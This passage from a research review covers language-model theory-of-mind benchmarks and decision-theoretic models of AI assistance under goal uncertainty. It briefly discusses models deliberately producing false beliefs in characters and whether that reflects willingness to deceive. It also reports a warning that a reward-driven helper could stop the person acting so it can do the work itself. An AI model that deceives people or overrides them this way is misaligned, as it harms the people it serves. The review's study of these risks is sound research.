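Someone who passes a false-belief test may still miss a hint or an insult, so ToMBench covers eight tasks and 31 abilities, with multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. Besides false beliefs, its stories test whether a model can recognise a tactless remark, a hint or a joke, and whether it can tell what argument might persuade somebody. One task, scalar implicature, is about what people imply by their choice of quantity words, such as "some" when they could have said "all".

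In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) ran recent models on most of ToMBench. They asked each question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and took the majority answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average, 80.7%. It got 99% on hints and 91% on false beliefs but only 65% on persuasion and 63% on scalar implicature, so a high score on false beliefs does not guarantee a good understanding of what people mean. *CogToM* (2026) covers a wider range, with 46 types of task and more than 8,000 items, and found that performance varied across 22 models, including GPT-5.1.

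### Making the model write out the beliefs

OmniToM is mainly meant to test whether a model that answers correctly also represents everyone's mental states correctly. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box but wrongly suppose that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob missed the move, so he should think Alice still believes it is in the box. Asking only where Bob will look would not reveal this error.

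OmniToM uses 895 stories from ToMBench. In the first stage, a model lists the facts of a story and the beliefs of each character, including beliefs about beliefs. Bawatneh and colleagues compare the model's list with a reference list and compute an F1 score, which penalises both wrong entries and missing ones. In the second stage, the model receives the reference beliefs and labels each one, for instance as true or false in the story, and as private, shared or known to everyone.

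The table shows some of the results. The first column is the percentage of ToMBench questions answered correctly, and the others are F1 scores out of 100 from the first stage.

| Model | Questions | All entries | Facts of the story | Characters' beliefs about the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7 | 61.6 | 78.5 | 52.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.3 | 55.8 | 80.8 | 51.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.1 | 56.5 | 86.1 | 42.3 |
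| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.8 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 45.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.0 | 58.0 | 81.1 | 48.0 |

The last two columns use the same scale, and they support the main finding that models were much better at recording what happened than at recording who believed it. Scores for recording beliefs were 26 points lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 points lower for Mistral Small. The first two columns use different scales, so subtracting one from the other does not measure a gap in understanding.

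Gemma ranked second of nine models at writing out characters' beliefs and last at answering questions. On false-belief stories, it wrote the best list of beliefs but answered only 60% of the questions correctly. Bawatneh and colleagues take the difference in rankings as a sign that the two tests measure different things. But most of the disagreement comes from Gemma. The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.40 for all nine models and 0.81 without Gemma. Clearer evidence comes from individual cases in which a model answered every question about a story correctly but wrote in its list that a character knew about an event that had happened in her absence.

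The labels show how well models recognise false beliefs, which matters for helping someone who is mistaken. Only 788 of the 22,343 reference beliefs are false. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 86% of the false ones correctly, GPT-5 61% and Llama 3.1 8B 25%, even though the models were given the belief and the whole story. Because false beliefs are so rare in the data, a model can miss many of them and still have a good overall score.

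OmniToM's absolute scores depend heavily on how answers are marked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists. It matched human annotations of 21 stories better than the other candidates did, but its F1 score was only 72.9, so a perfect model would probably score below 100. GPT-5 judged which entries matched. When Llama 3.3 replaced it as judge, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, though the models' ranking hardly changed.

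### Objections, and how designers have answered them

A model may have seen the test during training. Kosinski wrote tasks by hand to address this problem, and FANToM used newly generated conversations. Such material doesn't stay new for long once it is public, and FANToM had been public for more than two years when the 2026 re-run used it. Hu and colleagues use the term "training away" for a related problem with models that companies run as online services. The company can update the model using the questions that researchers submit, and the model then passes without reasoning any differently. OmniToM reuses published stories, but its questions require information that the original answer keys did not contain, so memorised answers are less useful. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* cites a call for tests that resist contamination by design. Until such tests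 exist, failures on old tests are more informative than successes, because exposure to the items should raise a model's score. Models still fall short of people on FANToM, even though they may have seen it.

Surface cues are a separate concern because they can help a model that has never seen the item. Written stories often state the crucial fact outright, such as that Carlos did not see someone move the apple. Kim and colleagues used conversations in FANToM because people rarely say what others do not know. But a language model wrote those conversations under instructions to make every departure and return explicit, so they also contain clear cues. A model would do well just by tracking who is present. That method is sensible, unlike matching words, but it would fail when someone stays in the room and stops listening.

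Generated conversations also contain errors. In one, Collin explains his family's New Year tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in and announces that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin thinks that Nina has not heard about the tradition. One of the models in the 2026 re-run reasonably answered that Collin thinks she has, because he mistakes her for Elena. Kim and colleagues had human annotators check the answers and removed about 9% of the question sets, but some faulty ones evidently remain, and these lower the scores of careful models.

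Unlike a helper, the model also reads the entire conversation from outside, including what Kailey missed. Kim and colleagues designed the test this way so that the model could not answer correctly about Kailey's belief just by reporting its own. A helper taking part in a conversation would miss things too, and would have to remember who had heard what last week or in another room. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that FANToM covers only small talk between strangers, who have no shared past from which to infer what the others already know.

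## Do systems that answer belief questions also act on the answers?

A model can correctly answer that a person thinks her cup is in the drawer, and so get full marks on the tests in the previous section, yet not tell her that it is in the cupboard. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to answer questions about another agent's mind or behaviour correctly, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to act well on what one has inferred. They argue that most theory-of-mind tests of language models are broken because they measure only the literal kind. A tester can usually assume that a human who can predict a colleague's behaviour will also use the prediction, but Riemer and colleagues argue that nobody can assume this of a language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the difference the "knowing-doing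 gap".

### A partner who always plays rock

Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They measured literal theory of mind by how often the model predicted the partner's next move, and functional theory of mind by regret:

regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is what the model earned in round t, and r*ₜ is what the best strategy against this partner would have earned. A player who chooses at random has a regret of about 1 point per round. The third column below shows the regret of a player that always made the best reply to the model's predictions.

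| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret if it used its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 correctly predicted its opponent's move in nine rounds out of ten but played only slightly better than chance. In early experiments, the models chose the three moves about equally often. That is the safest strategy against a clever opponent, but it misses most of the points available against one who never changes.

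The prediction scores need some caution, because continuing a pattern like "rock, rock, rock" is what a text predictor does best and takes little theory of mind. Mixtral predicted 96.7% of moves when it continued a record of the game, but 59.6% when Riemer and colleagues posed the prediction as a question, and 33.5%, which is chance level, when they also told it to reason first.

The DeepSeek model, the only one in the table trained to reason before answering, reversed the pattern, playing almost perfectly but predicting poorly. It also did badly in this game against partners that reacted to its moves, with a regret of 0.91. Riemer and colleagues conclude that neither ability implies the other. Their functional measure also tests only for good results, and the simple learning program achieved them by keeping a table of what had worked, without representing anyone's beliefs. *Large Language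 Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) makes the same distinction between success and understanding for persuasion.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, found a gap even among questions about the same story. They used language models to generate short stories about everyday life and kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged valid. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions, each with two options:

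1. Is Mary aware of the mould?
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
3. Mary paid. Was that reasonable?

The stories never mention what anyone sees or thinks, so the model must infer that nobody can see through a Pringles can. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models.

| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
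| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5, released in 2025, almost always recognised that Mary did not know about the mould, but in over a third of the stories it predicted that she would act as if she did. It did worse than two earlier reasoning models. The test has no results for models released in 2026.

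Most scores in the last column are below the 50% that guessing would get. GPT-4o called Mary's behaviour unreasonable in 85% of the stories, apparently judging her by what the reader knows. But the main character is always unaware, so the right answer is always "no" to the first question and always "yes" to the third. A model that tends to answer "no" would score very well on inferring knowledge and very badly on judging behaviour. "Reasonable" is also ambiguous, because buying mouldy crisps is a bad outcome even if Mary could not have avoided it. The question about what she will do has neither problem, so it gives the best evidence for the gap.

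Predicting what Mary will do still counts as literal theory of mind under Riemer and colleagues' definition, because the model does not act. But a helper deciding whether to warn her must also infer what she will do from what she knows, usually without first being asked what she knows.

### EnactToM: household tasks with private information

In *EnactToM* (2026), Juneja, Lu and colleagues measured how well agents act and how well they answer belief questions on the same tasks. They built 300 tasks in simulated 3D homes, nearly all for two or three agents. Each agent receives its own secrets, such as which cabinet an object belongs in, and some rooms are closed to some agents. Each agent can send only a few messages, and in more than half of the tasks it can message only certain others. Half of the tasks are purely cooperative, and in the rest agents also have private aims.

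A coding agent writes each task, beginning with a formal goal that combines physical facts with statements about knowledge. Kₐ(φ) means that agent a knows fact φ, either because a saw it or because somebody told a. The number of nested K's is the task's depth:

| Depth | Form | Example | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kₐ(φ) | Ann knows that the bowl is on the table | 112 |
| 2 | Kₐ(K_b(φ)) | Ann knows that Bob knows it | 79 |
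| 3 | Kₐ(K_b(K_c(φ))) | Ann knows that Bob knows that Cat knows it | 109 |

Every task must then pass several checks. A program confirms that the objects exist and that the goal has the intended depth. The system also translates the goal into an ordinary planning problem in which seeing a fact and sending a message are actions, and each message uses up part of the sender's allowance. If a planner can find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, the task is solvable in principle. Two language models also score the task on eight criteria, including whether every agent is needed and whether the secrets reveal how to coordinate. Finally, agents attempt the task with all the secrets made public, and the system rejects it if they fail. Without that last step, 51% of the generated tasks were impossible even with full information. Juneja and colleagues checked 50 tasks by hand and found that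 49 had the depth claimed for them.

An attempt succeeds if the physical part of the goal is true at the end, whatever the agents know. The goal's statements about knowledge are used only to write questions that each agent answers afterwards, such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in. A task that passes the depth check at depth 3 therefore has a depth-3 question attached, but the agents may be able to complete the task with shallower reasoning.

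Juneja and colleagues ran each task three times per model. The table shows the average percentage of successful attempts and of correct answers. The generator for the hard set was given more examples of tasks that current models had failed.

| Model | Standard: acting | Standard: answering | Hard: acting | Hard: answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
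| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini* | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| Kimi K2.5* | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2* | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

\* Some runs were missing and counted as failures.

On the hard set, no model completed any task in all three runs, while the models answered 45% of the questions correctly on average. Juneja and colleagues present this as a sharp gap between reporting beliefs and acting on them. The gap is smaller when both are measured over all three runs, because the models answered correctly in all three only 16% of the time on average. On single attempts, the gap is still very large, with about 5% of tasks completed and 45% of questions answered correctly.

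On the standard set, there is no general gap between how well models answer belief questions and how well they act. Both Gemini models acted better than they answered, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at each. Gemini Pro answered much better on the hard set than on the standard one, so the questions evidently did not get harder along with the tasks. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 40 tasks from each set, which is too few to rank models with similar scores. The safest conclusion is that current models coordinate badly when information is scattered and messages are scarce, and that their answers to belief questions are a poor predictor of how badly they coordinate.

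In one of the failures, three agents had to put a picture frame on the right cabinet. Agent 0 knew that the right one was cabinet 43, in the kitchen, but it could not enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knew that the frame was in a closet it could not enter. Agent 2 could go to both places but knew neither fact.

1. For four turns, agent 0 looked for objects and told nobody about the cabinet.
2. On turn 5, agent 1 asked agent 2 to fetch the frame and put it on cabinet 40, which was a guess.
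3. Agent 2 fetched the frame while agent 0 got on with other jobs, and on turn 10 put it on cabinet 40.
4. Agents 1 and 2 used messages to confirm to each other that the job was done.
5. On turn 16, agent 0 asked agent 2 to move the frame to cabinet 43, but by then the attempt was almost over.

Agent 0 needed only to send one message at the start. It had the crucial fact, and the others could not have known it.

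Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to breakdowns of this general kind. In seven, an agent held back a fact until a partner had already acted on a wrong guess. In another eight, an agent did something and never told the teammate who was supposed to know. One agent, for example, opened a fridge on turn 3 and never mentioned it. That is poor teamwork, but the silence alone cannot have made the attempt fail, because success depends only on the fridge being open. The share of failures *caused* by neglecting what others know may therefore be lower than 37 in 40.

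### A word game with an eavesdropper

A household task also tests navigation and memory. In *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025) tried to remove these demands by using a board game played entirely with word associations, which language models handle well.

Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, for instance *star*, *jazz*, *thunder* and *plane*. On each turn, Alice receives a secret code of three digits, such as 2-3-4, and gives a public hint for each digit, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and an eavesdropper, Eve, both try to guess the code. Eve does not know the keywords, but everyone sees the code after each turn, so she gradually learns what sort of hint goes with which number. She wins if she guesses two codes or Bob gets two wrong. Alice and Bob win if they last eight turns. Alice therefore needs hints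 that Bob can understand from the keywords but Eve cannot work out from the earlier hints and codes.

Human pairs won four of their ten games against Llama 3.1 70B. When Lupu and colleagues replayed these games with a language model as Bob, Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 17% and the other models at most 7%. Two simple programs that chose hints by word similarity beat all the language models they were compared with when both partners used compatible associations. The programs often failed with unfamiliar partners because they could not allow for associations that differed from their own.

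Lupu and colleagues also adapted two classic experiments with children. In one, a child finds pencils in a Smarties box and has to say what she had thought was inside, and what another child would think. In the game, a model playing Eve guessed the keywords. In separate prompts, the researchers then revealed the keywords and asked what Eve had thought they were, or what a second eavesdropper would think. Most models passed a weak version of the test, in which any answer other than the real keywords counted as correct. None scored above 10% on the strong version, which required them to repeat their original guess exactly. The strong version is strict, especially for the question about the second eavesdropper, who could reasonably guess different words.

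The other experiment adapts one by Piaget, who asked children what a model landscape looked like from someone else's position. Here, Alice had to predict Eve's guess. Eve found the code about 52% of the time, but on nearly every turn, every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that she would find it. They predicted this even on the first turn, when she could only pick at random from 24 codes, and even when the prompt stressed that she did not know the keywords. If Alice really expected Eve to guess the code, she should have chosen different hints.

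Surprisingly, Llama, from 2024, did better on these tests than newer reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1. This is only weak evidence that reasoning training damages theory of mind, because it comes from one older model, whose lead on the weak Smarties test was small and whose predictions of Eve's exact guess were less accurate than the others'. A model that always expects Eve to be right will itself be right about half the time. All these models are now old, and more recent results suggest the opposite.

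### Arranging what somebody will believe

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the false-belief task by giving a model a list of beliefs that characters should end up with. The model had to bring about those beliefs without talking to anyone. It could move objects, change their settings, and send characters into and out of rooms. The characters took no actions of their own and only noticed what happened around them.

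If the goal is for Liam to believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is really in the lobby, the model can put the machine in the kitchen, bring Liam in to see it, send him out and then move it. To give him a true belief, the model only has to let him see the machine where it is. Some goals involved beliefs about beliefs, and some combined two or three such problems. Each of the 120 goals was set in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, for a total of 600 tasks.

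GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as people on the false-belief tasks, while the other four did significantly worse. The human comparison is fairly loose, since the 40 participants attempted 15 tasks each after passing two easy ones to qualify, and they dragged objects on a screen while the models worked in text. People's results varied less across settings than GPT-5's did.

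Every model, like the human group, did better at producing true beliefs than false ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about six times lower when the goal included a false belief. If it had completed 90% of the true-belief tasks, for example, it would have completed about 60% of the others. False beliefs are harder to produce because the agent must also control what the character does not see. Slater and colleagues call the difference a positive sign for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because false beliefs are more likely to do harm. But since the difference reflects difficulty and people show it too, it is little evidence of whether a model would be willing to deceive. It is more clearly good news for helpers, which will mostly aim to give people true beliefs.

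The researchers also turned each task back into questions by giving the model a story in which the goal had been achieved and asking about every belief in it. On false-belief tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about one-eighth as high when it had to act as when it had to answer. GPT-5 showed no significant difference, although the threshold was strict (p < 0.001) and a small gap could have gone undetected.

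GPT-5's success in the planning study is compatible with the poor results of GPT-5.4, a later model, in EnactToM. In the planning study, one agent knew everything, moved everyone and had an explicit list of beliefs to produce. The agents in EnactToM knew only part of the situation, their partners were acting at the same time, and nobody told them that a partner's ignorance mattered.

### Why a correct answer may not lead to the right action

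There are at least three possible reasons why agent 0 kept quiet about the cabinet. It may never have inferred that the others did not know. It may have been able to infer this but failed to consider it when choosing what to do. Or it may have considered their ignorance and still planned badly, for example by putting its own jobs first.

The best evidence that models fail to consider what they could infer comes from SimpleToM, which repeated the questions about behaviour after showing the model its own answer about what the character knew.

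| Model | What she will do | With reminder | Whether it was reasonable | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5 | 82.8 | 15.3 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58.2 | 89.5 | 10.0 | 25.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0 | 96.9 | 24.9 | 84.1 |

With the reminder, Claude predicted behaviour nearly as well as it had inferred knowledge, so it could use the inference once reminded of it. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state hardly helped Claude or GPT-4o. Telling models to think step by step helped less than the reminder, and one example suggests why. GPT-4o had to predict what Emily's neighbour would do as she carried a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. It reasoned at length about the danger and concluded that he would keep his distance and call animal control, without considering whether he knew about the snake.

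We cannot tell from the reminder's effect whether the model had already inferred what the character knew or did so only when asked. This makes little difference for a helper, because the remedy in either case is to ask the question before choosing an action. But GPT-4o and Llama still misjudged most of the behaviour after the reminder, so they also had trouble using what the character knew to judge the behaviour. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, argue that GPT-4o lacks a coherent causal model of how mental states lead to behaviour. If so, its answers about knowledge and behaviour may come from separate processes, with nothing to keep them consistent.

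Riemer and colleagues tested planning separately from inference by telling Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to play in each round of rock, paper, scissors. It also knew the rules, so it should have won every time, but its regret was 0.24 per round, about three times that of the simple program, which had to discover everything by trial and error. Regret fell to 0.15 when the prompt emphasised maximising reward, and to 0.10 when the table of payoffs was also removed. Extra text in the prompt seems to have made the model play worse. Llama 3 70B is an older model, and the distilled DeepSeek model played the same game almost perfectly without being told its partner's moves.

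EnactToM rules out the explanation that the tasks are physically too difficult, because agents had completed each of them with all the secrets public. It cannot separate the other explanations, since it asks its questions only at the end, when agent 0 may well have realised that its partners had not known about cabinet 43. Juneja and colleagues found that the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5% when they allowed secrets that said whom to ask and what to pass on. That suggests that agents can carry out a plan for sharing information better than they can devise one, but with such instructions they no longer have to work out what their partners know or plan what to do about it. A more informative experiment would give each agent, before every turn, a correct list of what its partners know and leave it to decide what to do. If agent 0 then spoke up on turn 1, the problem was that it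 had not considered what the others knew, whereas a fault in its planning would explain why it still went off to open drawers.

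## How should a helper act when it is unsure of the goal?

A helper that has watched someone prepare lunch might estimate a 60% chance that she wants a plate on the kitchen table and a 40% chance that she wants it on the coffee table. The helper must still choose whether to put the plate somewhere, hand it to her, ask her, or stay out of the way. The best choice depends on how bad a mistake would be and how soon the helper could learn more.

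### A decision problem with a hidden goal

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, treat the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) in which only the person's goal is hidden. The person picks a goal from a finite list, such as dishes to cook or folders to open, and keeps it until the task ends. She and the helper take turns. The helper sees the state of the world and everything she does, and can always choose to do nothing. Rewards count only from her point of view. Fern and colleagues called the model an assistant POMDP in an earlier conference paper with the same title.

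Each goal the person might have gives the helper an ordinary planning problem, but the helper does not know which of these problems it faces. After each of her actions, it uses inverse planning to update P(g), the probability of each goal g. It does not model her beliefs, and assumes that her behaviour depends only on her goal and the true state of the world, so it cannot account for her being wrong about where things are. *NOPA* (2023), which describes a helper for simulated homes, also assumes that both agents see the whole world, and calls this assumption common in work on assistance with unknown goals.

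Even without false beliefs, the problem is hard to solve exactly. Fern and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect. Such problems are among the hardest a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for them. But the proof uses an unusual case in which the person's actions reveal nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. People usually reveal their goals as they act, so an approximate method may work well enough.

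### Averaging the cost over goals

The most common shortcut is Q_MDP, which chooses the action a with the lowest value of

Σ P(g) × C(s, a, g)

The sum runs over the possible goals. C(s, a, g) is the cost of taking action a in state s and then helping as well as possible, knowing that the goal is g. Researchers studying shared control of robot arms, in which a person steers and a computer assists, call the same idea hindsight optimisation.

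The table applies it to the plate, with made-up costs for effort and annoyance. The probability that she wants the kitchen table is p.

| Action | Cost if she wants the kitchen table | Cost if she wants the coffee table | Expected cost at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put it on the kitchen table | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Put it on the coffee table | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| Hand it to her | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait and leave it to her | 8 | 8 | 8 |

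The helper is unsure whether the person wants the plate on the kitchen table or the coffee table. If p is the probability that she wants it on the kitchen table, putting it there has an expected loss of 12 − 10p, while handing it to her has a loss of 5. The kitchen table is therefore the best choice when p is above 0.7, and the coffee table is best when p is below 0.3. Between those values, the helper hands her the plate, although that is not the best action for either goal.

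A helper could instead pick one goal at random, according to the posterior, and act as if that goal were certain. In the plate example, the average cost would be 6.8. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the two approaches and found Q_MDP safer when the quickest plan for the most likely goal would have put another likely goal out of reach, because Q_MDP kept both reachable. But in a problem where the helper had inferred the wrong goal, Q_MDP failed, while picking at random sometimes led to the right help.

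### Why Q_MDP never acts in order to learn

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, write that Q_MDP assumes the helper is uncertain of the goal now but will be certain after the next step. They call this assumption optimistic and rarely accurate for typical POMDPs.

Suppose the helper can also ask which table she wants, at a cost of 1, or pause briefly, at a cost of 0.5. Her answer would be reliable, while the pause would reveal nothing. Q_MDP assumes that the helper will know the goal after either action and then place the plate correctly at a cost of 2. It therefore puts the total cost at 3 for asking and 2.5 for pausing, so the helper pauses. It then faces the same choice and pauses again. The true total is 3 for asking, but 5.5 for a pause followed by a handover.

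A helper that planned for its own uncertainty would ask whenever an answer was worth more than the cost of interrupting. At p = 0.6, an answer lowers the expected cost from 5 to 2, so it is worth 3. At p = 0.95, putting the plate on the kitchen table has an expected cost of 2.5, and an answer lowers that to 2, so it is worth 0.5. If a question costs 1, the helper should ask when p is between 0.1 and 0.9.

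This reasoning depends on p being accurate. The overconfident helper in the tea example was 99.9% sure of the wrong drink, so it would have assigned almost no value to asking a question.

### When short-sighted help is enough

Fern and colleagues identified a class of problems in which a helper can ignore the value of information and still do well. The user must be competent on her own, the help must never make her worse off, and she must accept it whenever it suits her goal. Offering a shortcut to a folder meets these conditions, since the user can ignore a wrong suggestion.

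In these problems, the helper first rules out the goals that do not fit what the person has done. It then offers the step most likely to fit her goal, given the goals that remain. If she rejects the offer and takes a different step, at least half of the remaining probability is ruled out, because the goals that fit her step but not the offered one cannot hold more than half. If they did, the helper would have offered her step instead.

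She therefore rejects at most log₂(1/P) offers, where P is the probability that the helper first assigned to her true goal. With 16 equally likely folders, she rejects at most four. If the helper wrongly starts with a probability of 1/64 for the right folder, the limit rises to six. Fern and colleagues also constructed a case in which every helper makes at least half of log₂(16), or two, wrong offers on average, so no method can do much better in general.

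The plate is not in this class because putting it on the wrong table has a penalty of 12, compared with 8 for no help. For such problems, Fern and colleagues estimated the goal, chose actions with a short-sighted rule, and sometimes added a limited search of what might happen next. They report that their helpers substantially reduced people's effort in two game-like environments and in a task of finding folders on a computer. The search improved performance only slightly and took much more computation. None of these helpers could ask questions. Fern and colleagues expected a small amount of search to be enough to handle questions, but did not test this.

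### Two players with one goal

In the assistance POMDP, the person's way of acting is fixed. But a real person who knows that a helper is watching may act differently, for instance by reaching towards the coffee table to show where the plate should go. Assistance games, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, allow for this.

Both players act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here a_H is the person's action, a_R is the helper's, and θ describes the goal, which only the person knows. Solving the game means finding the pair of policies with the highest expected total:

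J(π_H, π_R) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, a_H, a_R; θ)]

A discount factor γ below 1 gives later rewards less weight. The helper does better when it knows θ, so it has a reason to ask or wait. The person has a reason to make θ easy to infer. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a person who does this *pedagogic*, and they call a helper *pragmatic* if it interprets her actions as deliberate signals. A *literal* helper assumes she acts as if she were alone.

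A small building task shows what can go wrong with a literal helper. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person will add one block before the helper adds another. The person wants either a wide shape, with both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, with one at the side and one on top. Suppose the helper initially gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2.

If she wants the wide shape, she must put her block at the side. If she wants the tall one and is building alone, either position is equally good as a first move. A block at the side is therefore twice as likely under the wide shape, which raises its probability to

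(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

The tall shape is still more likely, so the helper puts its block on top. If she had put hers on top, the helper would have added one at the side. Both cases produce the tall shape, so she cannot get the wide one. This happens whenever the initial probability of the wide shape is below one third. Assuming she is more rational does not help, because starting at the side is perfectly rational for both shapes.

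A pragmatic helper considers how the person it is helping would choose if she expected a literal, slightly unreliable partner. With β set at 1, that partner would complete the tall shape 88% of the time if she put her block on top, but only 66% of the time if she put it at the side. Someone who wanted the tall shape would therefore choose the top, so the pragmatic helper infers from a block at the side that she wants the wide shape, and completes it by adding a second block at the side.

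Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this method is optimal when every goal has its own signal and sending it carries no penalty for the person. In that case, doubt about the goal does vanish after one step, as Q_MDP assumes. Their proof applies to almost perfectly rational players, and they tested the method on a computed example with two shapes and no human participants.

The method could do harm if people do not signal as expected. Suppose someone who wants the tall shape builds as if alone and starts at the side half the time. The pragmatic helper would misread that move and build the wrong shape in 40% of all cases, compared with 20% for the literal helper. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic helper gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. That is true for someone who notices how the helper responds and adapts to it, but the added control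 does not help a first-time user.

### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Most earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the video game Minecraft in which a helper and a person build a house in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 places. Only the person sees the blueprint. Each place can hold one of ten types of block, counting air, and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players receive 1 point for each correct change to the blocks and lose 1 for each wrong one.

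The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. PPO could build houses when it knew the blueprint, but it hardly helped when it didn't know it. Its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the house from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. It chooses an action as follows:

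1. The network reads the history of the game. It predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next.
2. The search tries out an action for the helper and draws a response from the predicted actions of the person.
3. The search estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted houses.
4. The network reads the extended history, including the imagined response, and revises its prediction of the house. The search then continues from there.
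5. After many such trials, the helper favours the action that the search tried most often.

In the futures this search simulates, the helper learns only what the person's next actions would reveal, whereas Q_MDP assumes the helper will suddenly know the goal. The search can therefore assign value to waiting for that information. After each round of play, training corrects the predictions using the real blueprint and the actions the person took.

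Laidlaw and colleagues tested the helpers with two simulated people, one that imitated recordings of human players and one that combined imitation with planning. Using the latter, they compared AssistanceZero with two methods based on how companies train language models. *Pretraining* produced a helper that predicts the person's next action and takes it when confident, much as a code-completion tool does. *Fine-tuning* then trained that helper to imitate a human expert assisting others.

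| Simulated person | Helper | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Imitation | PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Pretraining | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
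| Imitation and planning | Fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero cut the second simulated person's work by 27%. With the first simulated person, it did equally well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so the network had learned to choose good actions directly. The best version of PPO received rewards only for its own actions, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could encourage a helper to stop the person from acting so it can do the work itself.

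The helper's performance also depended on which simulated person it trained with. Some simulated people chose nearly optimal actions, including one version that approximated Boltzmann rationality. They predicted real players' actions poorly and finished 96–97% of a house in five minutes, while real players finished 42%. Helpers trained with them performed worst. Simulated people based only on imitation predicted actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. Those that combined imitation with planning were nearly as accurate, built at about the human pace, and produced the best helpers.

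Sixteen people then built the same house with different helpers, in varying order and without being told which helper they had. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned helper and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others that were wrong in the same way.

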